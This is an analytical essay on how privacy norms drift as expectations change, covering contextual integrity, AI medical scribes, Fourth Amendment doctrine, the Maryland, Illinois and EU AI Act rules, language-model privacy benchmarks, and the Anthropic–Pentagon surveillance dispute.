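Suppose a man sees his doctor about a sore knee and mentions that he has been drinking more since his brother died. An AI scribe transcribes the visit and sends the transcript to a software vendor, whose system drafts the medical note. The table compares this with a visit where the doctor types the note.

| Parameter | The doctor types the note | The AI scribe sends a transcript |
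|---|---|---|
| Subject | Mainly the patient | The patient and anyone he mentions |
| Sender | The doctor, who chooses what to include | The clinic's software, which leaves nothing out |
| Recipient | The clinic's own records | The vendor and any contractors it uses |
| Type of information | What the doctor considers medically relevant | Every word of the visit |
| Condition of transmission | In confidence, for the patient's treatment | Under a contract that the patient has not read |

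When the scribe is new, it departs from the established norm on every row, so the clinic has to justify it. It probably could if the vendor only drafts the note. The doctor can look at the patient instead of a keyboard, and a fuller note may help the next clinician. But a leaked transcript would expose far more than a leaked typed note, and a patient who knows that a company receives every word may not mention his drinking. An evaluator might accept the scribe on condition that the vendor uses the transcript only to draft the note and deletes it once the doctor approves the note.

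Ten years later, nearly every clinic has a scribe, and patients rarely ask about it. Judged only by current norms, sending transcripts to a vendor is now a normal part of a medical visit. So is letting the vendor keep them and train AI on them, if the standard contract allows it. On this reading, the clinic no longer has to justify these practices, and anyone who objects has to show why they are wrong.

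The evaluation still reveals several problems, none of which depends on whether people find scribes strange. A leak would harm the man as much as before, and an insurer could still use the transcript against him. He also has less choice, because he can no longer find a clinic without a scribe.

The argument from medicine's purposes is less secure because it relies on patients holding back. Patients who have got used to the scribe may talk freely in front of it, perhaps without knowing where the transcript goes. An evaluator who considered only their candour would find that the objection had weakened as patients became less afraid. Part of the evaluation can therefore also shift as patients' attitudes change, which is a reason to give separate weight to harms that do not depend on those attitudes.

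The five parameters could also fail to capture a change in use, such as a vendor training an AI model on a transcript it already has, because the information may reach no new recipient. The computer scientist Anupam Datta urged Nissenbaum to add use as a sixth parameter. By 2019 she was increasingly persuaded, partly because a company can get around limits on sharing data by buying the company that holds it.

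A vendor could also infer things the man never said, such as a risk of depression from the pauses in his speech. Nissenbaum asks whether norms for the original data are enough to govern what companies derive from it. She thinks the hardest cases are raw signals such as mouse clicks and bare GPS coordinates. These signals appear to have no meaning in any setting, so no norm covers them.

### Whether norms drift as expectations do

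In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, the law professor Diamantis predicts that companies would exploit this kind of change if courts adopted the theory. Diamantis argues that norms could shift through small steps, much as Hartzog and colleagues fear expectations do. The scribe's vendor could start by drafting notes, then use transcripts to correct its software, then to improve its products, and finally to train a general model.

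In a passage of *Privacy in Context* that Diamantis quotes, Nissenbaum conceded that her framework appears to provide "no buffer against insidious shifts in practice". She hoped that the strength of social settings and their norms would stop such shifts.

Diamantis adds that judges' mistakes would accumulate in the companies' favour. A company can slightly alter a wrongly forbidden practice and try again, but people adapt to a wrongly allowed one and cannot easily force a new hearing. As a hypothetical example, if judges wrongly allowed a practice one time in ten, a company that tried ten versions would have a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>) of winning at least once, assuming independent rulings. The chance would be lower if judges followed earlier rulings against the company, but Diamantis doubts that precedent would help much, because judges would have to examine each setting afresh.

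Diamantis's claim that the theory offers no way back to an earlier norm is too strong, because Nissenbaum has a partial reply. She accepts that some norms may be established only because they suit powerful people, and hopes that the evaluation will expose the "tyranny of convention". In her 2010 book, the evaluator compared a new practice with an older one, but by 2019 she thought an evaluator could also judge a practice with no obvious predecessor. Someone could therefore examine the scribe in its tenth year without comparing it with typed notes.

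But someone has to start the evaluation. *What Is It About Location?* (Martin and Nissenbaum, 2020) treats a flow that follows established norms as respecting contextual integrity at first sight, so only a flow that breaks them needs further analysis. A judge who worked in this order would never evaluate the scribe in its tenth year. A careful judge would, because Nissenbaum's definition requires the norms to be "legitimate", but people seldom sue over something everyone does. Regulators could instead evaluate common practices at fixed intervals, whether or not anyone has complained.

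### Who decides what a setting is for

The evaluation also requires a reliable account of each setting's purposes, which Nissenbaum admits are often its most disputed feature. People disagree, for example, about whether medicine should put prevention before cure. The scribe's vendor could argue that medicine aims to improve treatment for everyone and that training on millions of visits serves that aim. The argument is serious, since Nissenbaum herself lets public health override a patient's wishes. Whether it succeeds should depend on what the model is for, because software that writes better notes serves medicine more directly than a general chatbot does.

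Nissenbaum has compared using a search engine to doing research in a public library, where borrowing records are confidential. Diamantis replies that Google would describe its users as consumers of its services, or even as the product it offers advertisers. Advertisers and the websites in the results would probably describe the setting in other ways. Diamantis had to hand over a driving licence to get a library card, so even if the library comparison is accepted, Google could argue that the same norm entitles it to identify people before they search.

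Diamantis expects companies to win most such disputes because they can pay for better lawyers and experts. The evaluation uses a long, unranked list of values, so a skilled advocate can usually find one that favours the client. The sociologist James Rule, whom Diamantis cites, doubts that conscientious analysts would reach the same conclusions from the same facts. One remedy would be to decide in advance whose view of the setting counts, such as that of the person the information is about. Diamantis thinks this would give up a defining feature of the theory, and concedes that rival theories may protect privacy no better.

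This objection is weaker in medicine, where doctors have sworn for centuries to keep patients' secrets and the profession can explain why. Chatbots have no comparable tradition. The woman who asked one about her sedative and her car accident wanted medical and legal help, but people use the same chat window for recipes and shopping. In 2011 Nissenbaum warned against seeing the internet as mainly a commercial enterprise, because that view seriously limits what privacy protection can aim for. If a judge treated the woman's chat as a commercial service, the company's wish to reuse it would look much more ordinary.

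### What people think of information they have already shared

Researchers can at least measure the norms that people apply. Martin and Nissenbaum (2016), in *Measuring Privacy*, asked 569 people to rate short scenarios that varied in who received the data and how it was used. Both factors strongly affected how well a use of "sensitive" information met people's expectations. Even people who scored as unconcerned about privacy on a standard questionnaire thought, on average, that the scenarios did not meet their expectations.

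Their later study examined attitudes to location data from public places, which police can often argue people have already exposed. Kirsten Martin, a business scholar, and Nissenbaum surveyed about 1,500 people from a nationally representative US panel. Each person rated 30 vignettes, such as an employer using data from a mapping app to work out whether someone was at a shoe shop. Software randomly chose the recipient, data source and place for each vignette. People gave their ratings by moving a slider from "Definitely Not OK" (−100) to "Definitely OK" (+100), without seeing the numbers.

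The survey had three versions. The simplest gave the recipient, source and place. Another added how long the tracking lasted, and the fullest also said what the recipient could infer, such as whether someone at a liquor store had a drinking problem. The researchers removed between 10 and 16 percent of each sample for careless answers. The lower rows of the table show how much better or worse people rated each recipient than a commercial location service such as Yelp, with other factors held constant.

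| | Place only | Place and duration | Place, duration and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 480 | 483 | 435 |
| Average rating of all vignettes | −28.7 | −36.0 | −46.2 |
| FBI | +45.6 | +33.2 | +10.1 |
| City emergency service | +42.4 | +16.7 | +4.4 |
| Family member | +33.7 | +23.0 | +19.1 |
| Data broker | +0.8 | 0.0 | −0.9 |
| Employer | −3.0 | −7.5 | −1.3 |

The recipient affected ratings far more than the source did. Ratings for cameras, phones, fitness apps and licence-plate readers were all within about ten points of those for social media posts. The recipient's effect is hard to reconcile with the idea that people give up their privacy in information once someone else has it, because it should then matter little whether the next recipient is a relative or a data broker.

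How long the tracking lasted had little effect once people knew what the recipient could infer. Martin and Nissenbaum concluded that people worry about long surveillance because of what it reveals. Kagan reasoned similarly in *Chatrie* when she wrote that a single trip to a clinic can be deeply private. The FBI's large advantage also shrank as the vignettes became more specific. In a smaller follow-up with about 300 online workers, naming a place lowered the FBI's average rating from about +30 to +12. A survey that asks about "location" in general may therefore make people seem more tolerant than they are.

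The vignettes did not say whether the FBI was looking for a murderer or a missing child, and such details might have raised its ratings. Taking part also seems to have lowered people's trust in business, which in a pilot study averaged −12 when the researchers asked about it before the vignettes and −26 when they asked afterwards. More importantly for drift, the study recorded norms at one time, and Martin and Nissenbaum deliberately left aside whether those norms were legitimate. If people came to accept data brokers, a new survey could accurately record the change but not show whether it was a loss.

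### Language models that learn the norms

AI assistants now have to make such judgments. For example, an assistant with access to someone's email and medical appointments must decide what to tell a colleague who asks why that person was away. Researchers have used contextual integrity to test how well language models do this. In PrivacyLens, a 2024 test described in *IDP-Bench* (2026), leading models leaked private information in more than 25 percent of interactions. They also often behaved differently when carrying out a task than when answering a direct question.

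*Privacy Conductor* (2026) cites a test of office assistants working from company documents, in which larger models and deeper reasoning did not solve the problem. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (November 2026), Ebead, Formanek and Leibo reported on simulated conversations between two language models, one holding private information and the other seeking it. The models gave the information to rightful recipients when they needed it, but also to people who were not entitled to it.

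*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes rewarding a model for reasoning about which disclosures suit the setting. Training on about 700 artificial examples substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure on PrivacyLens, and the model remained useful. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that later training on harmless, high-quality data can damage a model's sense of what to keep private. A company could therefore accidentally weaken an assistant's privacy norms while public attitudes stayed the same.

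Whether models would inherit drift depends on where their norms come from. *MPCI-Bench* (2026) lists tests based on the GDPR and on American laws protecting health records and children's data. Another test takes its correct answers from court decisions. These answers stay the same until someone updates them, although a ruling that relies on reasonable expectations may already contain some drift. Other researchers ask the public what is appropriate, and a model trained on those responses would learn the attitudes people held when they were asked, including any resignation.

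Both methods leave out much of Nissenbaum's theory. *Position* (2025) criticizes research on language models for using laws and popular preferences as substitutes for norms and ignoring the purposes those norms serve. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) makes a similar point and adds that individual preferences may not capture the collective side of privacy. A model trained this way would learn only current norms. In ten years, if every clinic's contract allowed the scribe's vendor to keep transcripts, such a model would probably approve of the practice.

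Models also learn from ordinary text, which will describe AI scribes as routine once they are routine. If assistants share a little too freely, their habits could become common practice, and later models could learn from text that reflects it. An old model could have the opposite effect, since it would keep applying the norms of the year it was trained. These predictions are untested because studies so far have measured models at a single time. Researchers could test them by giving the same vignettes to models trained on text from different years and comparing the answers with surveys from those years.

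### Where the law has used the idea

The theory has influenced policy more than court decisions. In February 2012, the Obama White House published a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights. Under its "Respect for Context" principle, companies were to use personal data in ways consistent with the context in which people had provided it. Companies and regulators could interpret "context" in many ways, so in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* Nissenbaum set out contextual integrity as the justification for such a principle. Congress never enacted the bill of rights. In 2025 Diamantis still treated the theory's adoption by courts as hypothetical and noted that American state privacy laws mostly rely on notice and choice.

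Some existing rules nevertheless resemble contextual integrity. Several of California's five factors, such as the type of information, correspond roughly to Nissenbaum's parameters. Nissenbaum also found all five parameters in American privacy rules for health and financial information. In her example, a clinic may give patients their own psychotherapy notes only if the psychiatrist has approved the release. The rule specifies the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the condition, and clinics cannot change it by routinely ignoring the condition.

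## Rules that do not depend on expectations

Nissenbaum's psychotherapy example works because a regulation lists the conditions for releasing the notes, so nobody has to ask what patients have come to expect. The regulation is a fixed-reference rule, meaning its limit is based on something other than current expectations, such as a statute's list, a property right or a historical baseline. Such rules should drift less than expectation-based standards. But someone still chooses the reference point and may be able to change it, the rule can weaken even if the reference point stays the same, and following the rule has drawbacks.

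### A historical baseline

*An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (Kerr, 2011) argues that the Supreme Court already works from a baseline, usually by intuition. The Court often tightens Fourth Amendment protection when a new technology makes evidence much easier for police to get, and generally loosens it when a technology makes evidence much harder to get. Kerr calls this equilibrium adjustment and compares judges to drivers trying to keep a constant speed through mountains.

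The theory starts from an imaginary "Year Zero" in which neither criminals nor police have any tools. Officers can watch people in public, question witnesses, search houses by hand and make arrests. Cars helped suspects move evidence, so the Court let police search cars without a warrant. Wiretaps let police listen without entering a building, and *Katz* restored the lost privacy. Because the limit on police depends on the balance of power between them and the public, people don't lose protection just by getting used to a device.

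Judges control this baseline and can disagree about what it requires. In *Chatrie*, Kerr told the justices that the *Katz* test merely identifies modern equivalents of a physical search, and so is not circular. He thought police had probably not searched Chatrie's records, partly because an optional service had not changed the government's investigative power much. The majority also compared the police with earlier officers but reached the opposite result. The majority's answer seems better, because police could find out who had been near a bank weeks earlier from a database covering hundreds of millions of people, and they had that power whether or not those people chose to turn the feature on.

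Christopher Slobogin, co-author of the 1993 survey on police methods, raised a similar problem in *An Original Take on Originalism* (2011). He noted that in *Kyllo* the majority looked back to colonial practice, while the dissent compared the imager with other modern tools. The colonial comparison is itself uncertain, because fires heated houses then and anyone could see the smoke from the road. Slobogin also thought the theory too static. People who know about modern police states may worry more about mass data collection than the framers did, and a baseline set in the framers' time would not reflect that. Kerr replied, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Defending Equilibrium Adjustment*, that the theory is meant to maintain the status quo and is not originalism, the view that the Constitution keeps its original meaning.

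That reply leaves open which status quo judges should restore. Suppose ten new technologies arrive, and after each one judges restore privacy to 95 percent of the level they treat as the status quo. After the tenth, people still have 95 percent of their original privacy if judges always use the original level, but only about 60 percent (0.95<sup>10</sup>) if judges use the level just before each new technology. A historical baseline can therefore drift too, but only if judges make errors in restoring it.

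Those errors may be hard to correct. Kerr noted that under *Davis v. United States* (2011), courts admit evidence that police obtained by relying on a binding precedent, even if the defendant gets that precedent overturned. Defendants therefore have little reason to challenge an old ruling.

### Property in personal data

Gorsuch's separate opinion in the Supreme Court's *Chatrie* ruling relies on property rights instead of expectations. The Fourth Amendment protects "effects", a word that in 1791 covered most personal property, and Gorsuch thought Location History qualified. Lawyers often describe property as a bundle of separate rights. Google let Chatrie edit, export and delete his records and had promised to protect them from unauthorized access. Gorsuch concluded that Chatrie held enough of these rights, including the right to exclude others, for the records to be his property. They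 remained his even though Google could also use them, just as a diner who hands car keys to a valet still owns the car.

State law supports this view. Virginia's computer crimes statute describes computer data as property, makes some unauthorized copying a crime and lets people sue if a violation injures their property. Texas and Georgia have similar laws, and Gorsuch cited a brief in which the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted more than half the states as treating digital records as personal property. A company cannot change these statutes by editing its terms. But the statutes do not necessarily decide who owns a particular record, and a court would probably consult the company's agreement on that question.

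A contract could therefore change the user's right. Suppose a company lets users edit, export and delete their records, then drops the export button, starts keeping deleted records for a year, and replaces "your information" with "service data" in its terms. Each change removes a stick from the user's bundle of property rights, and no court has said how many sticks a user needs to keep the right. In *Escaping Circularity*, Marinotti (2022) argues that the bundle cannot serve as an independent baseline, because judges describe it as something that law can reshape to suit changing values and policies. Marinotti thinks a stricter definition of property could, but Gorsuch used the bundle.

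Alito denied that Chatrie owned anything in Google's files. He argued that even if Chatrie did, police had received only a spreadsheet of facts about his movements, and nobody owns historical facts. By his analogy, if a robber wrote a private memoir, police could ask its proofreader whether the robber was at the credit union without searching the manuscript. This objection matters more as AI spreads, because a company could use a model to answer questions about someone's records without releasing any of them. Gorsuch answered that police search a person's data when they compel a company to look through it for them. If courts accepted that, police could not avoid the rule by demanding an AI-generated summary instead of the records.

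Kerr also doubted that Chatrie had enough control, since users could delete records but could not change where Google said their phone had been. Solove, writing on TeachPrivacy, thought the property theory worked better for the Fourth Amendment than for consumer privacy, but questioned whether people have the rights Gorsuch assumed.

The approach's main weakness is that it protects only people who can claim the record as their own. A driver has no obvious property right in a city's photograph of her car, nor does a passer-by in a stranger's doorbell video. The approach also lacks support on the Court, where no other justice joined Gorsuch's opinion. In *Judicial Conservatives Mostly AWOL in Chatrie*, Harper (2026) lamented that the others had missed a chance to improve the law.

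### Regulating whatever causes significant problems

Solove (2010), in *Fourth Amendment Pragmatism*, proposed dropping the *Katz* test and separating the question of whether the Fourth Amendment covers a way of gathering information from the question of how to regulate it. Courts often treat the two as one. Solove would extend coverage to any method that creates "problems of reasonable significance", so that courts could focus on how to regulate it.

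These problems go beyond lost privacy, and after *Chatrie*, Solove listed people becoming afraid to explore ideas, officials gaining unchecked power and police abusing what they collect. In the Norfolk case, a judge using this approach would not need to decide whether 176 cameras came close enough to recording everyone's movements. The judge could ask whether officers might use the database to identify protesters, and then consider time limits, audits and warrants. In a response published by the Cato Institute, Julian Sanchez found the critique of current law cogent. He suggested that unease about camera networks has less to do with any one person's privacy than with the government monitoring everyone.

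Judges would decide which problems are significant, and judges who have lived with cameras for years might think the problems are small. But they could examine more than public attitudes, such as whether people had stopped attending meetings or officers had misused a database.

The procedures could also weaken even if their coverage stayed broad. Solove cites a study in which judges eventually approved 98 percent of warrant applications, more than 93 percent of them on the first submission, after a median review of three minutes. If courts required warrants for many more kinds of information gathering, busy judges might have even less time for each application. Police would face delays in routine work, and judges might still provide little scrutiny. Solove therefore asks whether some data should be off limits even with a warrant.

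### Strict necessity in Maryland

Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act holds companies to a fixed limit, based on what they need to provide a product or service the customer has requested. The governor signed the Act in May 2024, with effect from 1 October 2025, but it does not apply to anything companies did with data before 1 April 2026, according to the *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act Summary* (2024) from CCIA, a technology industry group.

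Under the Act, companies may collect ordinary personal data only if it is reasonably necessary and proportionate to the requested service. They may process sensitive data only if it is "strictly necessary", and they may not sell it. Sensitive data includes health diagnoses, precise location, sexual orientation and data from known children, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The law blog Byte Back traces this use of separate rules for ordinary and sensitive data to a federal privacy bill.

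Most state privacy laws let companies process sensitive data if the customer agrees. Maryland limits this processing to what is strictly necessary, and consent does not appear to override that limit, according to *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act*, a guide from the compliance software company TrueVault. An earlier draft of the law required both strict necessity and consent. The limit matters as privacy expectations drift, because customers who have given up on privacy will probably click "agree", and under Maryland's rule their consent does not permit additional processing.

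Suppose the woman who asked a chatbot about her sedative lives in Maryland and her question counts as sensitive health data. The company may process it to answer her. Training a model on it isn't necessary for that answer, but the company could argue that training helps "maintain" the service, a word the Act uses. TrueVault found a similar difficulty with advertising. The Act lets people opt out of targeted advertising, which implies that some of it is lawful, but it is hard to see how a website visitor has requested it.

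Companies can also influence the limit by describing their products differently. A photo storage service could call itself "a photo assistant that learns from your library", and anyone who signed up would arguably have requested the learning. Maryland's rule does not depend on what customers expect, but if every product includes AI, requesting any product may count as requesting AI. The attorney general could counter this by asking whether the storage would work without learning from customers' photos.

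The statute's definitions leave gaps. Under the text published by the Maryland General Assembly, photographs, recordings and data generated from them are not "biometric data" unless a company generates the data to identify a specific consumer. Software that guesses a shopper's mood from her face might therefore not be covered by that category. The Act also excludes employee data, so it would not help a worker whose employer records meetings with AI. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. According to the privacy software company DataGrail, fines can reach $10,000 for a first violation and $25,000 for a repeat violation. The Act may also prevent a customer from letting a health app use her records to improve its diagnoses, even if she would gladly agree to it.

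### Bans in the European Union

Hartzog and colleagues recommend that lawmakers counter the slow normalization of surveillance by considering collective interests, regulating the design of technology and prohibiting some tools and practices outright. They criticize privacy law for encouraging people to ask "what is in it for me?" and ignoring how one person's choice affects others. A ban avoids this problem because it protects both the person who agreed to an app's terms and the friends who appear in that person's photos.

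Article 5 of the EU's AI Act contains such bans, which have applied since 2 February 2025. They include:

- building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation
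- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits.

A company that breaks these rules can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It cannot defend its use of an emotion-reading camera by showing that all other offices use them too.

The main weakness of these rules is their exceptions. Article 5 also forbids police to use live face recognition in public places, but they may use it to search for missing people and certain crime victims, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or find suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must first authorize this in its own law, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours. The ban does not cover police use of face recognition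 on recorded footage, which falls under the Act's rules for high-risk systems. EU lawmakers have postponed those rules. The Act also does not apply to systems used solely for national security.

EU lawmakers can add to the AI Act's list of banned practices as well as weaken it. The 2026 amendments that postponed the rules for high-risk systems also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The European Commission must consider each year whether the list needs changing, but only legislation can change it.

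### Illinois's biometric law

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the eye, hand or face. A company must tell people in writing why it is collecting this data and for how long, and get a written release. It must not sell or otherwise profit from the data, even with permission. It must destroy the data once it has served its purpose, or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first.

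The release is the part most open to normalization, because an employee who must scan a fingerprint to clock in may sign the form as routinely as any other paperwork. The ban on selling the data does not have this weakness.

Unlike Maryland's Act, the Illinois law lets people sue, for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per reckless or intentional one. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a company violates the law every time it scans someone without a proper release. White Castle, a restaurant chain, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. In August 2024, the legislature responded by limiting each person to one recovery for repeated collection by the same method, and it also allowed electronic signatures on releases.

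A worker who scanned a finger twice a shift for 250 shifts a year over four years could have claimed up to $2 million for 2,000 negligent scans under the 2023 ruling. Under the amendment, she could claim $1,000. The duties are almost the same as before, but a company now risks far less by ignoring them. The old damages were out of proportion to the harm, but lawmakers can weaken a fixed rule by cutting damages, even if they leave its limit unchanged.

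The law also exempts state and local government agencies, their contractors, and many financial institutions, so it does not itself stop the police from using face recognition.

### Data that the government buys

A warrant requirement protects people less if officials can buy the same information. Companies collect location and browsing data from apps and sell it to data brokers, who sell it on. In 2021 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy such data. The agency's analysts had received permission five times in two and a half years to search Americans' phone locations.

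The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would bar police and intelligence agencies from buying many of these records from brokers. The House of Representatives passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but it lapsed when that Congress ended without a Senate vote. In 2025, Montana became the first state to enact a similar restriction. After *Chatrie*, Lawfare warned that greater digital privacy was far from certain unless legislatures filled the gaps the ruling left.

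The strongest objection to limiting police purchases of data is that advertisers and foreign governments could still buy it. The Biden administration made this point when it opposed the House bill. Unlike police, advertisers cannot arrest anyone, but the objection does suggest restricting brokers' sales to everyone. If the limits cover only data for which police would otherwise need a warrant, they also depend on the *Katz* test and protect less whenever courts narrow it. A statute that lists the protected records avoids this problem, although brokers will keep creating new kinds of records that it doesn't list.

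### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government that buys data still has to analyse it. For most of the past century, governments that collected records on millions of people did not have enough staff to read them. Large language models remove much of that limit.

A dispute between the US government and Anthropic in early 2026 reportedly centred in part on Anthropic's attempt to keep its products from being used for mass domestic surveillance, according to the Congressional Research Service. Anthropic also refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the law had not caught up with AI. He said that officials can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale.

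The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. When Anthropic did not agree, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

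Anthropic and the Pentagon seemed to agree that mass surveillance was wrong, but they disagreed about which rule should forbid it. The "all lawful purposes" standard allows whatever the law does not yet forbid, including the analysis of purchased data. Anthropic's limit did not depend on the state of the law. But the Pentagon had a fair point that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide what the government may do. The government can also easily avoid one supplier's limit by switching to another. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and later added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. A statute would bind the government whichever model it used.

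### Keeping the data on the phone

Design rules change what a system can do. In July 2025 Google began storing Location History on users' devices instead of its servers, and Google says it can therefore no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. No court or legislature had ordered the change, and the change protects users regardless of what they expect or what a judge thinks of Google's terms.

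On-device storage protects privacy only in part. Police with a warrant can still search a phone they have seized, though they need a suspect first. Phone carriers still hold cell-site records, and other apps store locations on their own servers, so investigators can seek location data from those companies. On-device storage also would not help people recorded by someone else's camera.

Google can also change the limit on its own. A later update could copy the history back to its servers, perhaps to support an AI assistant that plans trips, and users might welcome the feature. Hartzog and colleagues' design remedy addresses this weakness because lawmakers could require companies to build protections into their products.

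The main drawback is lost evidence. If the Midlothian robbery had happened after the change, Google could not have searched its records for the robber, even with a valid warrant.

### Ageing, useful tools and repeal

The table compares the alternatives.

| Approach | What sets the limit | Who can move it | How it could still weaken | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical baseline | The earlier balance of police power | Judges | Judges adopt a later baseline or restore too little | Ignores new privacy concerns |
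| Property | The user's rights over the data | Companies and legislatures | New terms remove the user's control | Little help for people on camera |
| Solove's proposal | Significant problems caused by information gathering | Judges | Problems seem smaller, or warrants become a formality | More work for police and courts |
| Maryland's necessity rule | The service the customer requested | The legislature, and in practice companies | Companies describe their services more broadly | Blocks some uses that customers want |
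| Bans in the EU and Illinois | A list in a statute | Legislatures | Exceptions, narrow definitions or lower damages | Loss of useful tools |
| Limits on government purchases | The kinds of data covered | Legislatures | New kinds of data fall outside | Police lose data that others can buy |
| On-device storage | Where the company keeps the data | The company | An update or another company's records | Lost evidence |

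Fixed rules block useful tools. Sony did not sell its robot dog, Aibo, in Illinois because the dog recognizes its owners' faces. A complete ban on plate readers would stop Norfolk's police from using them to find missing people. Exceptions reduce this problem, but companies and officials can stretch each one. The EU's approach to live face recognition is a reasonable compromise because it names the permitted purposes and requires approval for each use. Almost any use could qualify under a vaguer exception for "public safety".

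Another objection is that fixed rules become outdated. The Stored Communications Act still contains a 180-day rule written for the email services of 1986. Hartzog and colleagues do not think lawmakers can solve this by trying to future-proof the law. Kerr expects legislatures to adapt faster than courts, and warns that even a tentative ruling may lead Congress to think the problem solved. Solove's *Fourth Amendment Codification and Professor Kerr's Misguided Call for Judicial Deference* (2005) rejected Kerr's advice that judges should defer to legislatures. Congress has not thoroughly updated the 1986 Act in four decades, which supports Solove's side, at least where Congress is concerned. A scheduled review, like the EU's annual review of its list of bans, would make officials consider an update but would not guarantee one.

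Legislatures can also repeal what they enact. In 2021 Virginia barred local police from using face recognition without specific permission from the legislature, and a year later the state allowed them to use it under certain conditions. But unlike a change in what people expect, a repeal requires a bill and a public vote, so opponents have advance notice.

Lawmakers also live with the same cameras and chatbots as everyone else. Hartzog and colleagues argue that getting used to surveillance affects lawmakers' sense of a fair trade-off as well as the public's. Expectations can therefore influence a fixed rule whenever the legislature revises it, though less often than they influence a court's standard.

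The earlier arithmetic shows how much the delay could matter. Suppose one new practice arrives each year, every practice goes to the legal limit, and people fully accept it. If the standard always allows 10 above what people accept, the accepted level reaches 100 after ten years. If a statute instead sets the limit at 10, and after five years the legislature raises it to 10 above what people then accept, the accepted level is 10 for the first five years and 20 for the next five. If the legislature never revises the limit, the accepted level stays at 10.
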